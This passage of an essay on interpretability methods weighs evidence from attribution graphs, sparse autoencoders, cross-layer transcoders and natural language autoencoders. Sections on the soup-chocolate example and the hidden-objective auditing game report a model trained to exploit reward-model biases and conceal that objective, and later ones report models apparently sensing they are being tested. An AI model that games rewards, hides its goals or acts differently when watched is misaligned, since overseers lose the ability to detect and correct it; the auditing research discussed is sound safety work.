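Supporters of attribution graphs can reply that error nodes show where an explanation is incomplete, and that an incomplete explanation can still be right about what it includes. The first point holds for the scrambled malware request, but not for attention or inactive latents, which do not appear as error nodes. A graph can therefore have high completeness and replacement scores and still omit the step a researcher most wants to understand.

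Whether the unexplained part matters depends on what the account claims. Suppose a graph shows that a latent adds 4 to the model's score for "Austin" and that an error node subtracts 4. The graph shows that something offsets the latent's effect, but not whether the latent itself causes the offset, because error nodes have no inputs.

If part of the error depends on the latent and cancels its effect, the graph gives the wrong prediction. The local replacement model treats the error as a fixed number, so switching off the latent there would lower the score for "Austin" by 4. In the original model, switching off the latent would also remove the part that cancels it, and the score would stay the same. The latent would write in favour of "Austin" without making the model more likely to say it. The researcher needs an experiment on the original model to find out whether this is happening.

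Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict such experiments. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph and measured how much the later latents changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is fairly strong evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter. But the comparison didn't include whether each effect was positive or negative, so it could not reveal cases where a latent had the opposite effect from the one the graph predicted.

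A second test compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. A claim that one latent affects another in a nearby later layer is therefore better supported than a claim about a chain of effects that runs through most of the model.

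Even these experiments can miss some of a latent's effects. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so their tests could not detect any effect a latent has by changing where the model attends.

The part of a computation missing from the graph can also bypass the part that the graph shows. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases favours chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

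As one might expect, the model's latents for reward-model biases contributed to the answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But the graph showed that this route was weak. Latents for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, supported "chocolate" more strongly and did not depend on the bias latents. Training seems to have given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is food.

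In this case the CLT captured both routes. If it had missed the stronger one, the researchers would have seen only the bias latents, and their experiment would still have produced "vegetables". They could have correctly reported that the bias latents affect the answer, but might have wrongly concluded that these latents are its main cause. A successful intervention shows that a route contributes to the answer, but not how much it contributes compared with other routes.

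A strong intervention can make a bypass harder to detect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero changed the model's answer too little. They suspect that their latents capture only part of each mechanism. If the rest of the model carries the same information by other routes, the negative setting may overpower those routes. The experiment then shows that the latents can change the answer, but not that the model needs them to produce it.

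The Dallas finding holds despite this problem if it claims only that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reach "Austin" by way of Texas. The California swap supports that claim, whatever other routes the CLT missed. A missed route could still refute the claim that the Texas route is the main one, and the known shortcut from Dallas to Austin already shows that it isn't the only one. Missed mechanisms are an even greater risk to claims that a model contains no mechanism of a certain kind.

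## Structure that comes from the tool rather than the model

An artifact makes part of a tool's description of the model false, because it adds structure that the model doesn't have. An omission is a different kind of fault, since an incomplete description can still be right about what it includes.

Artifacts are also harder to detect than omissions. Reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much a sparse dictionary has missed, but a dictionary can rebuild an activation perfectly and still divide it into parts that the model never uses. To find artifacts, researchers need a case where they know the correct result. They have tried models that have learned nothing, synthetic data with known features, repeated training runs, and a tiny network with hand-set weights.

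### Readable latents from untrained models

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so any readable latents found in it must come from something other than learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters against SAEs trained on three randomised versions of those models. The first version replaces every weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. The second does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The third is Pythia before training.

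In a stricter control, the model kept its trained weights but each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. The word "papers" then had no consistent representation, so an SAE should find almost nothing readable.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used only the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones where the latent was active. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the stricter control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models.

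The latents themselves help explain the result. In the largest model before training, one latent was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers", and latents like these are easy to describe because they respond to a single word. The average score did not show how the latents of the trained and randomised models differed. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of them still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, and the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to fit.

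One reply is that the SAEs may have described the random models correctly. Suppose the input to a layer is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of *D* are the directions that represent it. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* produces

*W***x** = (*WD*)**z**

The random layer's output has new directions, but the sparse list **z** is the same, so an SAE might recover it from the output too. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in the paper's toy experiments, small random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. The paper leaves open which of these effects explains the Pythia results.

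If this reply is right, the "papers" latent reflects a real difference in the activations when that word is present, but it would be a mistake to treat the latent as something the model had learned. The experiment therefore undermines the inference from a high average score to learned features, but not the claim that a model's activations distinguish a given word. The paper explicitly does not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

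### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity target, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

When some features were much more common than others, as seems true of real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each activation, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

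In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. Explained variance did not reveal that these designs had missed the features. The synthetic features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

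Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal SAEs with three partly untrained versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. In the first, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In the second, they let those directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active.

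Two of their tests need some explanation. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures how accurately it does so. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The results for BatchTopK were:

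| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline figures, baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing against the trained SAE's 0.72, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure (see table). Of the 30 comparisons on each measure, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing.

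Two of the random baselines are also only partly random, because their encoders still learned when to activate each latent, which is what the interpretability score tests. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

A decoder direction counted as "near" its start if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Such a direction can be 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **r** is the random start and **u** is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose, so it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the 0.8 limit still allows a lot of learning. But Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31, and the scores fell only to 0.64 for probing and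 0.68 for editing.

Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions match the model's features. The experiments don't show that trained SAEs are as bad as random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not judging SAEs themselves.

### Different runs, different latents

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If latents correspond to features of the model, changing the seed should not change them much. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order with different seeds. They paired each SAE's latents with the other's to make the average similarity as high as possible. Two paired latents counted as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions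 and between their decoder directions.

In SAEs with about 33,000 latents for a small Pythia model, 42% of latents had a match in an SAE trained with a different seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. SAEs with the older ReLU encoder and sparsity penalty agreed more often across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

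A larger study had a more favourable result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one run had a close counterpart in the others. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The figure cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionaries differed and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

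They then removed latents from the SAE's copy of the activations to see how much each kind mattered. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable ones did much less harm to the copy and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

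The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered similar regions of the activation space, so they were not pure noise either. For example, suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so the two SAEs have no latents in common at a threshold of 0.7.

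A region that reappears is evidence of some structure in the activations, but it doesn't show which directions within it the model uses. These regions are also large. By one measure, the directions of the unstable latents spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the activations have.

Seed dependence most weakens claims that a particular rare latent is one of the model's own units, or that a dictionary lists everything the model represents. It weakens claims about common, stable latents less. A researcher whose finding depends on one latent doesn't need a better tool to train a second SAE and check whether the latent reappears. But reappearance doesn't prove that the latent is the model's own, because a bias in the training method can produce the same artifact every time.

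### Dictionary size and absorption

The researcher also chooses how many latents a dictionary has, and that choice changes the units it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE, so it must have been missing information. Others could replace latents in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly.

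Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the directions of a first, to see whether the first SAE's latents could be broken down further. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether Einstein appears as one unit or several therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary. This weakens the claim that the model has a single Einstein feature, but not the claim that its activations carry information about Einstein. The researchers suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for other ways to find the model's basic units.

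Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a subtler problem. Paulo and Belrose recount an example in which an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent may fail to activate on "lion".

The sparsity penalty can reward a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for combining two features in one latent. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for "starts with L" and the second for "lion", so the activation for "lamp" is (1, 0) and the activation for "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both latents to reconstruct "lion", each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If the second direction is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the SAE can reconstruct "lion" with that latent alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly,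 but the second has a lower penalty.

Someone who tested the general latent on "lamp", "lemon" and "ladder" would reasonably label it "starts with L". If it then stayed off for "lion", they might conclude that the model had not registered the first letter, even though the information is still in the activation. Absorption therefore undermines claims based on a latent being inactive. For example, a latent used to detect dangerous behaviour could miss particular cases without any sign in the reconstruction error. Claims based on the latent being active are safer, since the words that activate it still start with L.

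### Circuits with missing steps

CLTs can also produce artifacts in the connections between latents. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose true computation is known, because the researchers set its weights themselves. The network takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer tests for the differences with four neurons:

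*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)
*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)
*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum inside is 1 + 1 − 1, so *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, or neither does, *i* is 0. The network needs both steps, and removing the second-layer neuron prevents it from giving the answer.

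A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the latents each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the results for both layers at once. The other four handled cases where one of the pairs was equal. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table, whereas ordinary transcoders kept the second step.

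Sparsity favours the lookup table because an active latent can write to later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. For a true input, a two-step description needs at least one active latent in each layer, whereas the CLT needs only one in total. Some CLTs have a penalty that also grows with the length of what each latent writes, but this only partly corrects the problem. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The penalty treats these as one long vector, with length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate latents wrote the same vectors, their lengths would add up to 4.

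Even if the CLT always gives the right output, the difference can matter outside the training data. For example, when *a* = 2, *b* = −2 and *c* = *d* = 1, *e* is 3 in the original network, so *i* is 2 and the network gives a positive answer even though *c* and *d* are equal. Someone who knew the two steps could predict this, but someone who thought the network had memorised four combinations would have no reason to expect it.

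The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained with a matching set-up had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs from a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, most of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while with ordinary transcoders it built up steadily across the layers. One would expect both patterns if CLTs move later steps into early latents.

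The clearest disagreement was over how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. With ordinary transcoders, the researchers found latents for words about selling and latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering with them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

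They found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb latents. The CLT's graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence, while the other graph suggested that it relied heavily on general grammar.

The steering results favour the grammar account, since the latents affected the model on text it could not have memorised. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the ordinary transcoders might have added steps that aren't in the model. The CLT and the transcoders also came from different training projects, so something other than their basic design could explain the disagreement.

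A CLT that merges steps could wrongly suggest that a model memorised an answer or finished a computation earlier than it did. It is less likely to show an intermediate step that isn't there, so merging is unlikely to explain the Texas step in the Dallas example. The direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because merging steps could create or exaggerate such a shortcut.

### Can benchmarks identify a better dictionary?

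If tools produce artifacts, it would be useful to have a test that ranks dictionaries by how few artifacts they contain. The standard set of tests for SAEs is SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures by repeating each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores of several SAEs as they trained, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

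Two measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as between doctors and men, and tests whether ablating a few latents removes it. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one category, such as a profession, disrupts the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features of synthetic data, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

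Sparse probing was more reliable, especially a version with 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeats. Chanin also tested a version of sparse probing with different tasks on synthetic data, and scores generally rose as dictionaries came closer to the true features. He could not check automatic interpretability or causal editing this way because they need real text or a real language model.

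Even the better measures did not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of one design, training each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed.

This also affects how to read the results from partly random dictionaries. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the usual one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE and the one with a fixed random decoder differed by about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which makes their comparison less noisy, but the scores may be close partly because the test isn't sensitive enough.

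The audit mainly undermines claims that a new SAE design is slightly better than an old one. It doesn't show that any particular finding is false. This is a problem for the argument for waiting, since someone waiting for a better SAE needs a way to recognise it.

### From average scores to individual latents

Most of these scores are averages over many latents, so they can overstate the quality of the latents that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that the usual scores weight every latent equally, although some contribute far more than others. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs with thousands of latents each. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they accounted for over 30%. The latents with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable and more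 likely to duplicate one another. A researcher tracing a circuit may therefore depend heavily on latents that are worse than the average suggests.

By the same reasoning, a poor average can't show that a particular latent is an artifact. Even if most of a dictionary's latents were artifacts, researchers could still test the rest one by one. For example, a low benchmark score for the whole dictionary would not change the result of the California swap.

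The causal editing results don't necessarily undermine this reply, even though a dictionary whose directions stayed close to random could also move Paris to Japan. That test uses training to search for the set of latents that best produces the edit. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, the search may succeed even if few of them match anything in the model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before the swap, so they had much less freedom to find a combination that happened to work.

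Even an edit made with nearly random directions shows that the activation for "Paris" carries information about the country and that changing this information changes the answer. It doesn't show that any of the latents involved is a feature.

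## A tool for finding hypotheses and a tool for proving them

A sparse dictionary can give a researcher a correct idea even if most of its latents match nothing in the model. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they show there is good reason to accept it. If a chemist guesses a molecule's structure after a dream, the dream is not evidence for or against that structure, because the evidence comes from experiments on the molecule.

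A researcher can use the same latent to find a hypothesis or to prove one. If a "Texas" latent only gives her the idea of trying the California swap, she doesn't need a guarantee that it is accurate, because a misleading latent would only waste some of her time. But if she cites the latent itself as proof of the Texas step, every fault in the dictionary weakens her claim.

Philosophers have questioned whether anyone can separate discovery from justification so sharply. Scientists usually reason their way to a hypothesis from what they already know, and that reasoning often gives them some reason to believe it. A bad source doesn't refute a hypothesis, but researchers still have to consider the source when they choose a test and interpret the result. For example, if a researcher labels a latent "Texas" after reading twenty passages on which it is active, those passages can't confirm the label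 because she chose it to fit them, so she needs to test it on new ones.

### Known and unknown concepts

The distinction may help explain why sparse autoencoders do well in some studies and badly in others. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the bad results come from tasks where the researcher picks the concept beforehand, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic. In their account, sparse autoencoders do well when the task is to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

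They suggest a reason for the difference. An SAE's copy of an activation loses some information, so a classifier that uses the latents has less to work with. But nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE's dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and varied enough to include unexpected ones.

In the headline study, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines with this concept receive more engagement". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including prompting a language model for ideas. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

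Once researchers have a hypothesis like this, they can label the headlines for the concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the latent. If the latent was active on only half of the headlines that contained the concept, the new labels would include the other half. But an alarm that relied on the same latent would miss half of the cases it was meant to catch.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs on known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider those problems the most important. A more serious problem is that SAEs may not be the best tool for discovery either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan found that SAEs looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

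In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly used SAE-based classifiers to quickly find spurious correlations in a dataset, which they then cleaned up. They thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs given more time. The distinction between discovery and justification explains how researchers can use a flawed tool safely, but to judge whether it is worth the effort, they also need to compare it with other ways of finding the same leads.

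### Is vague interpretability already useful?

Smith and colleagues explained why their team would put less effort into SAEs. One reason was that simpler classifiers had done better at detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

In the discussion that followed, one participant compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labelled examples. Such methods can give a quick first impression, but their results are inconsistent, with strange omissions and boundaries that someone has to correct by hand. The participant added that once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labelled examples will probably work better.

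Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of this and said he had always treated SAEs as fancy clustering. He wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". He doubted that complete and highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the approximate kind.

That argument works for some purposes and not for others. Marks says many people hoped SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. A vague account is of little use for that plan because the danger might lie in what it leaves out, and he accepts that these people have good reason to be disappointed. An imperfect tool can still help researchers find leads. If its suggestions are easy to test, it may still be worth using even when only one in five proves correct.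 Marks's argument is therefore a reason to use current tools now, but it doesn't support untested claims.

Marks and the DeepMind team start from almost the same premise, that a promising method should show some benefit today. They disagree about which tasks test a method fairly. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar data, so the failure of SAEs at that task is weak evidence that their latents are inaccurate. Neel Nanda replied that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, that SAEs had many known faults, and that finding good uses shouldn't be so hard if they worked well. He thought most of their appealing uses were in making discoveries and generating hypotheses.

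Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and relies partly on gender. Without examples that separate gender from profession, researchers can't train a probe for gender alone, but they can read the latents' labels and remove the latents that seem to be about gender.

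Deleting gendered words also worked well in a later test. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had expected. This made him less confident that the method would work on harder tasks, but he still thought the general argument was sound. The use he has in mind needs more accuracy than discovery does. Researchers running an experiment can set aside some labelled data to check that the gender information is gone, but in a real case of the kind he describes, they wouldn't have that data and would have to trust the labels.

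### The hidden-objective game

A discovery tool is easiest to judge when someone already knows the answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up such a case as an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, and auditors tried to uncover this objective. The biases were fictional, and the training included teaching the model about them. The model that recommended chocolate for soup was of the same kind.

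The researchers know what they trained the model to do, so they can recognize a correct answer even if the auditor reached it with a bad tool or by guessing. The game therefore measures only discovery and doesn't require the auditor to show that any latent matches a feature.

Auditors used SAEs among other tools, but semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning rather than their exact words, was also a good baseline. An auditor with access to the training data can use it to look for suspicious passages without examining activations. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised, so fewer tasks need interpretability. The auditors' success is weaker evidence for SAEs because another method could also produce leads, though this doesn't imply that the SAEs' leads were wrong.

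The game may also have been easier than a real audit. Marks notes in another comment that the training data explicitly discussed AI systems with this objective, which was plausibly quite important for every technique the team tried. A model that picked up an unwanted objective by accident might not have been trained on any such documents.

Another technique in the same research, called fuzzing, adds noise to a model's activations to try to make it reveal something it normally conceals. At the best noise level the team tested, the model revealed its hidden goal in about 0.7% of its answers to questions about its odd behaviour, and Marks describes the result as negative. An auditor who already knew the goal could recognise those answers, but one who didn't would have to spot roughly one revealing answer in every 140. A tool for finding hypotheses can make many errors and still be useful, but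 only if the right hypothesis stands out from the wrong ones.

### From a lead to evidence

Outside such games, nobody has a record of the right answer, so researchers have to test a lead in a way that could prove it wrong. Fixing the prediction in advance helps. A researcher who suppresses a latent, sees the model's answer change, and only then decides what the latent meant can fit an explanation to almost any result. If she writes down "Sacramento" before she tries the California swap, nearly any other answer counts against her hypothesis. She should also fix the strength of the intervention in advance, because trying ten strengths and reporting only the one that worked gives the hypothesis ten chances to pass.

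The prediction also has to distinguish the hypothesis from similar ones. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagines a latent that seems to represent harmful intent but actually tracks "schmarmful intent", a concept of the model's own that correlates 0.98 with the human one. Either label is good enough to suggest a hypothesis, but to show which is right, a researcher needs cases that fit one concept but not the other. The commenter suggests using latents to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it, instead of how a person would classify the request.

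An intervention isn't always an independent test of the graph. Anthropic's researchers often use constrained patching, which changes some latents and holds other computations in a chosen range of layers at their original values. They concede that this guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment.

A small example makes the reason clear. Suppose latent *s* has a strength of 2 and its connection to latent *t* has a weight of 3. The graph then gives the edge between them a value of 2 × 3 = 6. If the researchers switch off *s* and hold everything else that feeds *t* fixed, the input to *t* falls by

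(2 − 0) × 3 = 6

The experiment matches the graph exactly only because it repeats the graph's multiplication, so it would match just as well if neither latent corresponded to anything the model uses. Nothing guarantees how the unfrozen parts of the original model will respond to the change, or which word the model will then predict, so an unexpected answer such as "Sacramento" is better evidence than a fall in the strength of a neighbouring latent.

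Even the California swap still depends partly on the tool. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the swap as the best standard available because the answer came from the original model and could have refuted the explanation. But they point out that the latents the researchers changed belonged to the transcoder.

A researcher could reduce this dependence by making the swap without a dictionary. For example, she could take the average activation on prompts about Californian cities, subtract the average on prompts about Texan cities, and add the resulting direction while the model processes the Dallas prompt. If the answer became "Sacramento" again, an artifact of the transcoder could not explain it. She would have used the graph to form the hypothesis and a separate method to test it.

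### Explanations in fluent English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the Anthropic tool that describes activations in sentences, make it especially easy to mistake a lead for a proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced them in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain, an NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short fragments of text about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

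‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, with an English description in place of the list of latents. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained about 60–80% of the variance.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The descriptions are fluent because of this training, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

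Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that everything in the description is true. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the apologetic words alone. If someone replaced the remark about bad news with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

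Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so the score favours truth to some extent. But deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the score rewards closeness to the right subject even when the claim is false. Both trends were noisy, and the share of made-up claims did not fall during training. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment did not test the kind of claims that matter most for safety, such as claims about what the model is trying to do.

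An NLA can be a very good source of leads, though. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating one such user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to search the fine-tuning data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses. The faulty data would be equally convincing evidence if they had found it on a hunch.

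Claims about beliefs are harder to confirm. NLA descriptions suggested that a model sometimes believed it was being tested even when it never said so. The researchers compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and made the test prompts more realistic. The NLA's measure moved in the expected direction each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the typical format of a benchmark, would have responded in the same way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the state exists than that it is a belief.

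Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least. Other means exist for checking a hypothesis about faulty training data, but there may be none for a hidden objective in a model that the public uses, since nobody planted the objective and nobody knows the answer.

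In the auditing game, an automated auditor equipped with an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. Earlier auditors using tools such as SAEs had not managed this. It is a clear advance in discovery, but the researchers could confirm the answer because they had built that cause into the model.

The criticism is convincing against anyone who treats a description as proof, but it goes too far if it implies that hidden objectives are generally untestable. If a description suggests that a model adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score from a reward model, an auditor can ask the model for recipes and check them for chocolate. Objectives that would affect behaviour only in rare circumstances are harder to test, as are beliefs that would lead to the same behaviour as the alternatives.

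Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting what identifies an activation separately from claims about what it does, and marking those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also propose a way to run such tests that takes few resources. A researcher edits one claim in a description and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score gave that claim no support. If it does, she adds the difference to the original model's activations and observes how the model behaves.

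In one experiment with a simple game, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" in this way changed the model's outputs. This shows that the edited information can influence the model's choice, but the test still reuses the reconstructor. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may be reacting to it as it would to a new instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that the model already held the belief the description attributed to it.

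### What the tool never suggests

Testing can rule out false hypotheses, but it doesn't reveal the ones a discovery tool missed. A biased discovery tool also biases what researchers test, so their findings can be individually sound and still give a distorted picture of the model. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs mainly recovered the most common features in their synthetic data. Researchers who drew all their hypotheses from such an SAE might never test a rare feature, however strict their experiments were.

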